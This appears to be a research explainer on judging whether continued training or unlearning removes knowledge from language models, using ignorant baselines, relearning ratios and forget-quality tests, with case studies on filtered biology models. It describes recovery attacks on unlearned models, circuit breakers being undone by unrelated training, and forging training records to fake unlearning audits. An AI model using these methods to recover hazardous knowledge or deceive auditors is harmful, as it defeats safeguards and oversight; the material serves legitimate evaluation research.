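# Reference models for genuine ignorance: judging whether continued training has removed knowledge

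## Knowledge removed or knowledge hidden: why a comparison model is needed

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities are determined by billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. The weights start out random. The model predicts each token in a batch of real text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, the model can finish a sentence about the capital of France or the structure of a virus, because facts help with prediction.

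This first stage, pretraining, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rewriting History* that anyone who has a checkpoint, along with the state of the training algorithm at that moment and the text that came next, can rerun the following stretch of training on the same text or an edited version of it.

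Continued training gives an already trained model more training in next-word prediction. To try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject (the target subject), researchers remove that subject from a body of text and train the model further on what remains (the retained text). The procedure does not directly train the model to forget. Researchers hope that the model will gradually lose the knowledge it no longer trains on and keep the rest, so that the resulting model (the treated model) resembles one whose training text never contained the target subject.

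Continued training is attractive because it takes much less computation than training from scratch. To compare filtered with unfiltered text, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, added 1 billion tokens of continued training to existing models. That study added material on a subject rather than withholding it, but the saving in computation is the same. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so it used medicine as a stand-in subject. Lizzo and Heck (2026) note in their survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, that retraining from scratch trivially removes unwanted data but in most cases requires too much computation to be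 feasible.

### Two explanations for a lower score

If the treated model now does worse on questions about the target subject, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights without affecting the answers. The same ambiguity arises with people. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) studied 29 Dutch adults whom Dutch families had adopted from Korea as small children, and who had not learned any Korean since. The adoptees got 46% right on a test of Korean childhood vocabulary, and a comparison group of 29 Dutch adults who had never learned Korean got 48%. Without the comparison group, it would seem that the adoptees had kept nearly half of a child's vocabulary.

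Before the vocabulary test, both groups had spent 10 to 12 days learning to tell apart three Korean consonants that Dutch does not distinguish. They started equally badly, but the adoptees improved much faster. So although the adoptees had apparently forgotten everything, they had retained some knowledge of Korean for about three decades that neither the vocabulary test nor the first listening test detected.

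A language model is in the adoptees' position if it was trained on Korean during pretraining, has since been trained only on Dutch, and no longer answers questions in Korean. Its Korean has been removed if the model is now no closer to knowing the language than a comparable model that was never trained on it. Its Korean has been suppressed if it no longer shows in the model's ordinary answers but remains in the weights, where someone can recover it with little effort.

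The distinction comes from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to take specified knowledge out of a trained model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by their designers' intent and concludes that methods meant to erase knowledge often only restrict the model's output. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) places a weakening of the internal traces between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, and reserves "true forgetting" for equivalence to a model retrained without the data. Both that definition and the definition of removal above have to refer to a second model, because "no closer than a model that never had it" has no meaning for a model examined by itself.

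### Why the score alone cannot decide

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a steep fall in score is not sufficient evidence that knowledge has been removed. The researchers trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. So little training seems unlikely to erase so many facts. To check, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies taken early in the training on new people recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and copies taken at the end recovered to 96%. One invented person's birthday cannot be inferred from another's, so the retraining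 must have restored the model's ability to give answers it still stored.

A slower decline in recall is no easier to interpret. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for A (hometowns, employers and so on) came from one half of the possible answers, and those for B came from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although A never reappeared in the training text, and then declined slowly.

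The collapse happens because the network represents questions about hometowns in much the same way, whoever the person is. An update that pushes the new people's answers towards B's half therefore pushes everyone's answers the same way, and the model ranks wrong answers from that half above A's correct ones. The differences between one A fact and another barely change. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the common push makes its predictions about them worse, so training partly reverses it. When the researchers subtracted the common push from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which is real loss caused by damage to individual facts. A falling accuracy curve can thus contain both suppression and removal, and nobody can tell from the curve alone how much of each there is.

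Waiting to see whether the knowledge returns does not help either. Palit and colleagues repeated the exercise with OLMo 2 1B, an openly released model, and tracked real facts that it already knew. After training on invented people, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. After training on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered and kept falling even when the model had learned every new fact. Deleting the single strongest direction from each change in the weights brought most of the old facts back, even though the loss had looked exactly like erasure.

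It is unclear how far this carries over to continued training on filtered text. The new material in these experiments was narrow, and the collapse did not occur when the new answers covered the whole range of possibilities. Retained text is broad, which suggests slow and genuine loss of knowledge. But it also lacks precisely the words that would be correct answers about the target subject, which suggests that training pushes the model away from all of those words together. We cannot tell from the score which has happened.

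### The counterfactual question

We need to know how the same model would behave if it had never encountered the subject. Comparing the model before and after treatment is easiest, but it doesn't answer that question. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses distance from the original model to measure how much has changed, and distance from models retrained without the data to show whether the change is the right one. A model can change a great deal without behaving like one that never learned the subject, for instance by answering every question about Korean with nonsense.

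Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the text, so two runs on identical filtered data produce somewhat different models. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore uses the whole range of models that such runs could produce as its reference point. A treated model within that range is as ignorant as anyone could require.

The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch on the retained text. Researchers use continued training because they cannot afford to train that model, so they need a substitute for the comparison. This substitute, called an ignorant baseline, can be a model, a score or a set of facts that shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the target subject.

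### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can hold a treated model against a baseline in three ways, which differ in how hard they press.

Direct questions are the least demanding test. The tester asks about the subject and counts correct answers. The tester must still choose what to measure, because a model may give a wrong answer while assigning a high probability to the right one. Ren and colleagues raise this point against tests that look only at the most probable output. Even a full match with an ignorant model on direct questions would not show that the knowledge had been removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a model which had learned to copy an ignorant model's answers still relearned the subject faster than the ignorant model did.

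The tester can next try to draw the knowledge out without retraining the model, by rephrasing the question, supplying only part of it, or having a program search for a string of characters that unlocks the answer. Ren and colleagues report an experiment in which such a search recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material. But recovering a fact doesn't prove that the model had kept it. Some attacks skip words and directly tune the numbers that represent the input, and these are powerful enough to make a model produce facts it has never seen. Without an ignorant model to try the same attack on, the tester would count those facts as hidden knowledge. Failure to recover a fact is also inconclusive. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a state in which methods that change the weights slightly or not at all recover nothing, but further training restores performance.

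The third kind of test is relearning, in which the tester trains the model on the target subject and records how fast its performance rises, as Choi and colleagues did with their adoptees. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), an early attempt to measure how much knowledge unlearning hides and how much it removes, retrained models that had gone through several common unlearning methods. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy whenever the model had acquired the knowledge in pretraining and had kept its other abilities.

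Relearning is the most demanding test for hidden knowledge, and it also depends most on the baseline, because any competent model learns when taught. With invented biographies, a tester can get around this by teaching some facts and testing others. The facts of a real subject are connected, so a model that studies half of a virology textbook will do better on the other half even if it began in complete ignorance. A rise in the score therefore means little unless the tester knows how fast an ignorant model would have improved. A relearning test that measures only the final score can also miss an early advantage. Choi and colleagues mention an earlier study of people who had taken Korean courses for about two years, in which adoptees no longer had any advantage in hearing Korean sounds over classmates without early exposure.

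### What a good ignorant baseline needs

The baseline must have had no exposure to the subject. This is hard to arrange because information about a subject also appears in documents about other things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models can pick up abilities from short runs of tokens in otherwise harmless documents. *DETER* (2026), a study of models that never received the flagged medical documents, warns that a model may still learn a subject from the retained text after careful filtering. If the baseline learns the subject this way, a treated model with a good deal of hidden knowledge looks no better than the baseline, and evaluators mistake suppression for removal.

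The comparison model must also match the treated model in general ability. A smaller or less trained model reads and reasons less well and learns any new subject more slowly. Compared with such a model, a treated model that has truly lost the subject can relearn it so quickly that it seems to have kept hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues guard against this by giving their filtered and unfiltered models the same design and the same number of tokens. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models in each pair saw the same number of examples. Choi and colleagues matched their two groups on age, education, sex, number of languages known and visits to Korea. They could also rule out that the adoptees were better at distinguishing speech sounds in general, since both groups did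 equally well with sounds from various other languages.

The two models also need to be equally familiar with the test format, a requirement that is easier to overlook. Zheng and colleagues treat performance on a task as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. A baseline that has hardly ever seen a multiple-choice question will do badly on one for reasons unrelated to the subject, and in a relearning test, the first part of its training will go towards learning how such questions work. Its score will then be lower than ignorance of the subject alone would produce, and the treated model will again appear to know more than it does.

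Finally, both models must be tested with the same questions, scoring rule and attempts to draw out knowledge. The relearning tests must also use the same text, number of steps and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Otherwise, differences in procedure may cause a difference between the curves.

No affordable baseline has all four properties, and the candidates in use give up different ones:

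- A full-size filtered model, which researchers train from scratch on data without the target subject, comes closest to the counterfactual and costs the most.
- A small filtered model applies the same recipe at a scale that a university laboratory can afford.
- An earlier checkpoint of the treated model's own training run, from before it had learned the subject, requires no new training if the developer has kept it.
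- A model with an early knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text should have entered its training data, cannot have read about later events.
- Invented facts, such as biographies of people who do not exist, are unknown to every model until someone plants them.
- Chance performance, the score that random guessing would earn (25% on questions with four options), requires no comparison model at all.

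## Measuring the distance between a treated model and an ignorant one

With an ignorant baseline in hand, a researcher still has to decide what it means for the treated model to match it. Research on unlearning has a strict answer, called exact unlearning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, define it for a training procedure A, a dataset D, and a part of that dataset, D_f, that the model should forget. An unlearning procedure U starts from the trained model A(D) and produces a new one. It is exact if

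$$P(U(D, D_f, A(D))) = P(A(D \setminus D_f))$$

Here D \ D_f is the data without D_f, and P is the probability distribution over the models a procedure can produce. If we ran both procedures a very large number of times, they would produce each possible model equally often.

The standard compares distributions because randomness in training means that even two runs on the same text produce different weights. If the treated model had to match the weights of one particular retrained model, a second retrained model would also fail.

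Nobody can therefore establish exact unlearning from a single treated model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, presents the equation as equivalent to a condition that does apply to a single model. The condition is that training on the remaining data could have produced the model. This is weaker than the equation, because a procedure that always produced the same unusual but possible model would meet the condition and still violate the equation.

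Exact equality is very demanding, so researchers often allow a tolerance. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, describe the usual one, (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. For any property that a model might have, it requires

$$e^{-\epsilon}\,(p_{\text{retrained}} - \delta) \;\le\; p_{\text{treated}} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,p_{\text{retrained}} + \delta$$

where the two p's are the probabilities that a retrained and a treated model have the property. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a property that 20% of retrained models have must occur in roughly 17% to 23% of treated ones. With both set to zero, the condition is exact unlearning again.

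These probabilities cannot be obtained for a large language model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for such models, because retraining is generally infeasible and outsiders cannot get the training data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also warns that definitions based on a retrained model generally cannot be audited. In practice, researchers compare a readout, a number they can compute from a model, such as its accuracy or the time it takes to relearn. The choice of readout limits what they can detect. Hsu and colleagues made imperceptible changes to pictures that image classifiers were supposed to have forgotten. For over 7% of these pictures in one standard dataset, the changed versions revealed traces of knowledge that the originals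 had not.

### Why one baseline run is weak evidence

Readouts also vary between training runs. There is reason to expect the most variation on the forgotten material, because a model's training data constrains its responses less on material it hasn't seen.

When image classifiers are retrained without some of their data, their accuracy varies more on the missing data than on other data. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) retrained a classifier three times without 1% of its training pictures, each time with a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 1.23 points on the pictures left out. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports wider variation when a whole category is left out. Classifiers retrained without any lamps got 34.5% of lamp pictures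 right, give or take 8.6 points, while their accuracy on the remaining data varied by about 0.1 points. Classifiers retrained without babies still got 93% of baby pictures right, presumably because the labels were broad enough for other pictures to teach the same answer. Some of the variation may come from scoring fewer pictures, but a researcher with only one classifier retrained without lamps could easily misjudge the ignorant score by ten points.

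Language models vary too. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a model with different seeds on facts about invented authors, leaving out the authors to be forgotten. For the profession of one missing author's father, the copies gave the answer "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. The copies broadly agreed on which professions were plausible. They also shared their pretraining, so models trained separately from the start could differ more.

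A single baseline can establish little. Suppose the treated model is ignorant, and its score is drawn from the same distribution as the baselines' scores. It will then outscore a single baseline half the time by luck. It will outscore all of three baselines one time in four, and all of nineteen baselines one time in twenty, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Few laboratories will train nineteen filtered models, but one baseline can still be informative if the gap is far larger than any plausible scatter. Small models trained with many seeds give at least a rough idea of that scatter.

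### The gap-closed score

The gap-closed score expresses the treated model's fall in accuracy as a fraction of the distance from the original model to the ignorant baseline:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{original} - \text{treated}}{\text{original} - \text{ignorant}}$$

Suppose the original model answers 70% of virology questions correctly and the ignorant baseline answers 40%. A treated model that answers 55% correctly has closed half of the gap, for a score of 15 / 30 = 0.5, and still answers questions that an ignorant model could not. At 40% its score is 1 and it matches the baseline. At 31% its score is 1.3 and it does worse than a model that never studied virology. Treatment probably damaged its general abilities or taught it to avoid correct answers. A model needs some information about which answers are correct to avoid them reliably, so a score well above 1 can be a sign of hidden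 knowledge.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) already judged unlearning methods on a scale from the original model, the starting point, to the retrained model, the ideal.

Results from *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* show how the gap-closed score can overstate a method's success. The original classifier correctly classified 99.96% of the pictures to be forgotten, and the retrained ones averaged 61.48%. After the unlearning method NegGrad+, accuracy was 68.78%, which gives a gap-closed score of 0.81. But accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell, from 61% to 49%, and a model that had merely become worse at recognising pictures would also have closed part of the gap. The score should therefore be reported alongside performance on unrelated subjects.

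The fraction of the gap closed also becomes unstable when the original model had little of the knowledge to begin with. If the original model scores 44% and the baseline 40%, a treated model at 42% has closed half of the gap. If the baseline had scored 42% with another seed, the fraction for the same treated model would be 1. Even a fraction of 1 on direct questions does not rule out suppression.

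### The relearning ratio

The relearning ratio applies the same comparison to the speed of learning. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a target level, such as 60% on a set of virology questions. It should lie above both models' starting scores and within reach of both.
2. Find a good learning rate for each model. One shared rate looks like equal treatment, but it may happen to suit one model and slow the other down. It is fairer to try the same list of rates on both models and keep each model's fastest run.
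3. Count the tokens of virology text that each model needs before it reaches the target.
4. Divide the treated model's count by the ignorant baseline's. If the treated model needs 12 million tokens and the baseline needs 40 million, the ratio is 0.3.

The measure is based on the anamnesis index, which Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) introduced for image classifiers in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*. Earlier studies had reported only how long an unlearned model took to relearn, which depends on the model and dataset. Chundawat and colleagues divided this time by the time taken by a model retrained without the forgotten classes. They measured both times as the number of training steps needed to come within a margin α of the original model's accuracy. They allowed a margin because some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy in very few steps but took very long to recover the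 rest. They suggest a margin of 5 to 10%, since a wide margin pushes every result towards 1 and a narrow one makes the results erratic. All their models relearned on the same learning-rate schedule, so tuning each model separately is a refinement of the original index.

A ratio below 1 points to stored knowledge because the two models are matched in everything except earlier exposure to the subject. If they read equally well, know the test format equally well and study the same text, the one that learns faster must have started with some useful knowledge. Chundawat and colleagues' own method, applied to one network design on three datasets, reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 0% in every case. The index still ranged from 0.30 to 0.81, so the models differed a good deal in how quickly they could recover those classes.

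Without the division, high accuracy after relearning is easily mistaken for proof of hidden knowledge. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one relearning technique raised accuracy on a forgotten class to between 33% and 92% in classifiers that had been fine-tuned as an unlearning method. The same technique raised accuracy to between 39% and 86% in classifiers that had never seen the class. These classifiers also had the higher average over ten classes, at 70%, compared with 59% for the fine-tuned ones.

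A ratio above 1 must mean that something is making the subject harder to learn. It can't indicate especially thorough removal, because the ignorant baseline already has no knowledge of the subject. Treatment may have damaged features that the model needs for learning in general, or it may have trained the model to avoid the subject, a habit that relearning must first undo. Chundawat and colleagues suggest that values far above 1 arise when unlearning changes the weights so drastically that the intervention becomes detectable.

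Their results include three values above 100. They attribute these to retrained models that reached the target in a single pass through the data, which made the denominator very small. The three unlearned models also classified only 41%, 57% and 39% of pictures from the remaining classes correctly, compared with 60%, 85% and 83% for the original models. Neither the small denominators nor the lower accuracy suggests unusually deep ignorance.

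The two effects can also cancel. A treated model that starts with useful knowledge but learns slowly because of damage might end up with a ratio of exactly 1. The balance can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) gave image generators 50 training updates on material they had supposedly forgotten, and compared them with a retrained model. On handwritten digits every unlearned generator recovered less than the retrained model, but on photographs of faces every one recovered more. A useful check is to have both models learn an unrelated subject that is new to both. If the treated model is slow there too, a ratio near 1 on the target subject may not mean the knowledge is gone.

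The ratio of the treated model's token count to the baseline's can depend heavily on the target level. Suppose the baseline needs 10 million tokens to reach 50% and 38 million to reach 65%, while the treated model needs 2 million and 30 million. The treated model is 8 million tokens ahead at both targets, but the ratio is 0.2 at the lower one and 0.79 at the higher one. The same head start is a smaller share of the tokens needed to reach a higher target, so researchers should report ratios at several levels. They should also divide one baseline's count by another's to see how much chance contributes. If two ignorant models need 36 and 44 million tokens, ratios between 0.82 and 1.22 can arise without any stored knowledge.

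### Comparing whole sets of answers

An average score can hide differences between two models, so some researchers compare the full spread of their responses. The best-known example is the forget-quality test in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The test's reference model is a "retain model", which has been trained on the authors to be remembered but never on those to be forgotten.

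For each question about a forgotten author, the test computes a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The numerator is the average probability that the model assigns to five wrong answers, and the denominator is the probability it assigns to a correct one. The exponents adjust for length, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the correct answer gets 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.2, R is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the correct answer. A model that is guessing should have values nearer to 1, though R will also vary with how natural the wrong answers sound compared with the right one. The correct answer, ã, is a paraphrase because the model may have learned the original wording from its training text, which would inflate that wording's probability.

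A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios from the treated model with those from the retain model. For every value of R, it calculates the share of questions at or below that value for each model, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. It was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when comparing a model trained on all the authors with one trained without the forgotten ones, which is very strong evidence that the two distributions differ. It was 0.90 for two different models trained on the same authors and tested on what they had learned.

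Maini and colleagues chose a ratio over raw probabilities because two retain models with different seeds can assign very different probabilities to the same answer. They also considered a method from a 2023 unlearning competition that builds a distribution of outputs for each data point, but it requires more than 500 copies of the model, which is not feasible for language models. None of the four unlearning methods they tried passed the 0.05 threshold when the task was to forget two authors. With more authors to forget, some models reached high forget quality but were no longer usable.

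The test is still used, for example in *TULIP* (2026), but it does not meet the formal standard. It compares distributions over questions, whereas exact unlearning compares distributions over training runs. Because all the numbers come from one treated model and one retain model, the test does not measure variation between seeds.

A high p-value is also weaker evidence when the test has few questions, because such a test will miss large differences. With two authors, who supply 40 questions, the shares must differ by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level, while with twenty authors and 400 questions, about 10 points is enough. A method can therefore appear to forget better only because it had fewer authors to forget.

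The choice of reference answer also affects the result. Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model to make the forgotten answers less probable, to a model that was supposed to forget two authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still recited forgotten answers word for word. When they used the original answers as the reference instead of paraphrases, it fell to −31.05. Even the p-value of 10⁻⁵ is clear evidence that the model differs from an ignorant one, so the test would mislead only someone who used forget quality to rank methods and rewarded any improvement.

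As an alternative, Cho and colleagues let each model write its own answers, 100 per question, and measure how probable the other model finds them. They add up the average differences in log-probability in both directions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{retain}}(x)}{p_{\text{treated}}(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{treated}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{treated}}(x)}{p_{\text{retain}}(x)}\right]$$

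Two identical models would have a distance of zero. Since real training runs differ, the researchers first compared retain models trained with three different seeds and treated that distance as the smallest a method could realistically be expected to reach. No unlearning method came near it, and some left the model further from the retain models than it had been before treatment. When asked about the father's profession, a retain model guesses something sensible, such as dermatologist. A model treated with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives", and another treated model sometimes replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject. An ignorant model would hardly ever give either response. The treated models therefore don't behave like ignorant ones, but this doesn't show that they kept the facts, since damage alone can produce gibberish.

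### Why the weights cannot prove removal

All these measures are based on a model's behavior. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights cannot show that it never trained on particular data, because the same weights can arise with or without that data.

Thudi and colleagues start from how training updates a model's weights. At each step, the algorithm computes an adjustment for each example in a small batch, then changes the weights by the average. A different batch may have almost the same average. Suppose someone takes the complete record of a training run and replaces every batch that contained a certain document with one that lacks the document and has nearly the same average. The result is a plausible record of a run that never used the document and ended with the same weights,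 apart from small errors of the kind that differences in hardware cause anyway. They call this forging.

They prove that forging becomes easier as batches grow, because the averages of large random batches are close to each other. They also tested forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For a step that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the error per step was around one millionth. When they drew substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

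If unlearning only requires weights that could have arisen without the data, the owner of a model that already has such weights can claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model. The training record doesn't prove unlearning either, because the owner can forge it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. An owner has to show an outside auditor that they ran a suitable procedure.

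Later work has reduced the threat of forging but not removed it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites a finding that exact forging is unrealistic because tiny errors in computer arithmetic grow during training. It also shows that a randomly chosen example will almost never serve as a forgery unless someone engineers the data for that purpose, which a dishonest owner would do. *zkUnlearner* (2025) provides cryptographic proofs that an unlearning computation took place, as well as defences against two known forging attacks.

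Forging probably wouldn't work for an entire subject. A single image of a seven has thousands of near-substitutes among the other sevens. If the retained text contained no virology, a forger would have to find batches of text on cookery and law that push the weights in the same direction as a virology textbook, thousands of times over. The digit experiment doesn't test this, because even its small pool of substitutes was a random sample of the whole dataset.

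The argument also concerns a model's history. In the case of continued training, nobody disputes that the original model read about the target subject, and the open question is what the treated model still knows. Proof that the developer deleted the filtered documents would not show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can also learn the subject from the retained text. An audit of the procedure can establish which text went into training, but someone still has to test the resulting model against an ignorant one.

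## Full-size models trained from scratch on filtered data

The closest available approximation to genuine ignorance is a model trained on filtered data with the same number of weights, design and amount of training as the original. If the two models differ only in their training text, any gap between them comes from the missing documents. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match such a model. They note that a model may give partly correct answers even if it never saw the documents, so the lowest score is not necessarily the best.

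A reference model has to be the same size as the model it is compared with, because larger models learn more from the same documents and so miss more when the documents are absent. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained some on all proteins and others on a set without viral ones. One test measured how well a model could rank mutated viral proteins by their performance in the laboratory. Filtering made a statistically significant difference only in the two largest sizes, where it lowered the rank correlation by 0.068 and 0.124.

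The computation needed for relearning also depended on model size. To catch up with its unfiltered counterpart on one group of viral proteins, a filtered model of 150 million weights needed about 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The 3-billion-weight model needed 14 to 24. It has 20 times as many weights, so each token takes about 20 times as much computation to process, but the total rose at least thirtyfold. A researcher who used the smaller model as a baseline for the larger one would have expected relearning to take far less computation than it did.

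### A filtered model and its unfiltered twin

The fullest public example comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose 6.9-billion-weight models were mentioned above. They targeted biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon. They tested the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions.

The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more, half from the web and half from scientific papers, Wikipedia, and collections of questions and instructions. They stopped at 550 billion tokens because by then the unfiltered model could answer just over half of the WMDP-Bio questions. If it had learned little of the subject, there would have been no gap to measure between it and the filtered models.

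The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on the subject. This stage flagged 8.4% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.4% in the second. The second stage used a classifier, a small model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to clear the flagged documents that seemed harmless.

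O'Brien and colleagues combined these stages in several ways. Their "strong filter" removed every suspect document. Their "weak filter" did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it kept suspect documents that the classifier cleared, so only 5% of the documents in that phase were removed.

Filtering left less text to train on, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once, until they too had seen 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter, they also replaced the removed documents with suspect ones that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing about the same. Otherwise, a low score in biology might have meant only that the model had less practice with scientific prose. The models had the same design and training settings, so the researchers could attribute the differences between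 them to the data.

### What ignorance looked like

The researchers tested knowledge of the subject in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four options. In the cloze format, the options never appear together, and the researchers calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted it for length, and counted the answer with the highest adjusted probability as the model's choice.

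| Model | Cloze | Multiple choice | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 24.4% | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 26.8% | 34.0% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing on the 1,076 cloze questions would score between about 22.4% and 27.6% in 95% of cases. Both filtered models score within that range, and the unfiltered model scores far above it. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models beat the 25% expected from guessing by nine or ten points, possibly because the options contain clues. A treated model that scores 35% on those questions may therefore be as ignorant as the filtered models.

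The general scores hardly changed on average, although scores on individual tests changed more. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the weak-filter model scored 54% and the matching unfiltered model 47%. Ignorance of virology can't explain that improvement. Some of the difference between the two models must come from the changed mixture of text or from chance, and a gap of a few points on the target subject could also come from either.

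The filtered models also showed how an attack can make a model appear to have hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to find a small change to the model's internal activity that made it answer correctly, then applied the same change to other questions. The change worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even with the filtered models, but not on cloze questions. The researchers suspect the attack brought out general tricks for choosing among options.

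### Relearning from papers on the subject

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on papers about the target subject for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They ran this training four times per model, adjusting all the weights in two runs and only a small set of added weights in the other two. The filtered models improved but still performed noticeably worse than the otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

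For comparison, the researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This safeguard, added after pretraining, scrambles the model's internal processing of text on a forbidden subject and is meant to leave other processing intact. A small amount of training on the papers returned that model's score to about the unfiltered model's level.

The researchers stopped at 305 million tokens, so an ignorant model needs at least that many to catch up. This lower limit can still bound the relearning ratio. If a treated model reached the unfiltered model's level after 30 million tokens under the same conditions, its ratio would be below 0.1. If the treated model also failed to catch up within 305 million tokens, the experiment would set no bound on the ratio at that level, and the researchers would have to compare the models at a lower level.

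Relearning this slow can still be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these training runs costs about $50 and that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering for less than $100. They assume that 305 million tokens are enough for recovery. O'Brien and colleagues observed less recovery than this assumes, but a few thousand extra steps would add little to the cost. Maiwald and colleagues' own filtered protein models caught up for at most about $80. A low dollar cost of recovery therefore does not prove that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

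Researchers also can't take the number of tokens from another study. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 254 million weights on Wikipedia without its biology articles. These models needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. In *DETER*, a filtered model of a billion weights needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to do the equivalent for medicine. The counts differ by a factor of almost a thousand, although both studies filtered the subject out of the training data. The studies used different subjects, models and training settings, and *DETER* chose the learning rate and schedule that let each model catch up fastest.

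A model's score can rise without the model learning facts. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberately false biology to the training of filtered models, hoping to make the subject harder to learn, but the models' scores went up on several tests. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Some of the improvement in any relearning test may have the same cause, and an ignorant baseline trained on the same text will show that part of the improvement too.

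### Training on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings but replaced the papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the target subject did not change. The model with circuit breaking rapidly recovered its knowledge of the subject, although the new text was not about it.

This contrast is strong evidence of suppression. If WikiText had taught the answers, the filtered models would have learned them too. The circuit-breaking model must therefore have already had the knowledge in its weights, and general training undid whatever was blocking it. The test is also convenient because the tester doesn't need a collection of texts on a possibly dangerous subject.

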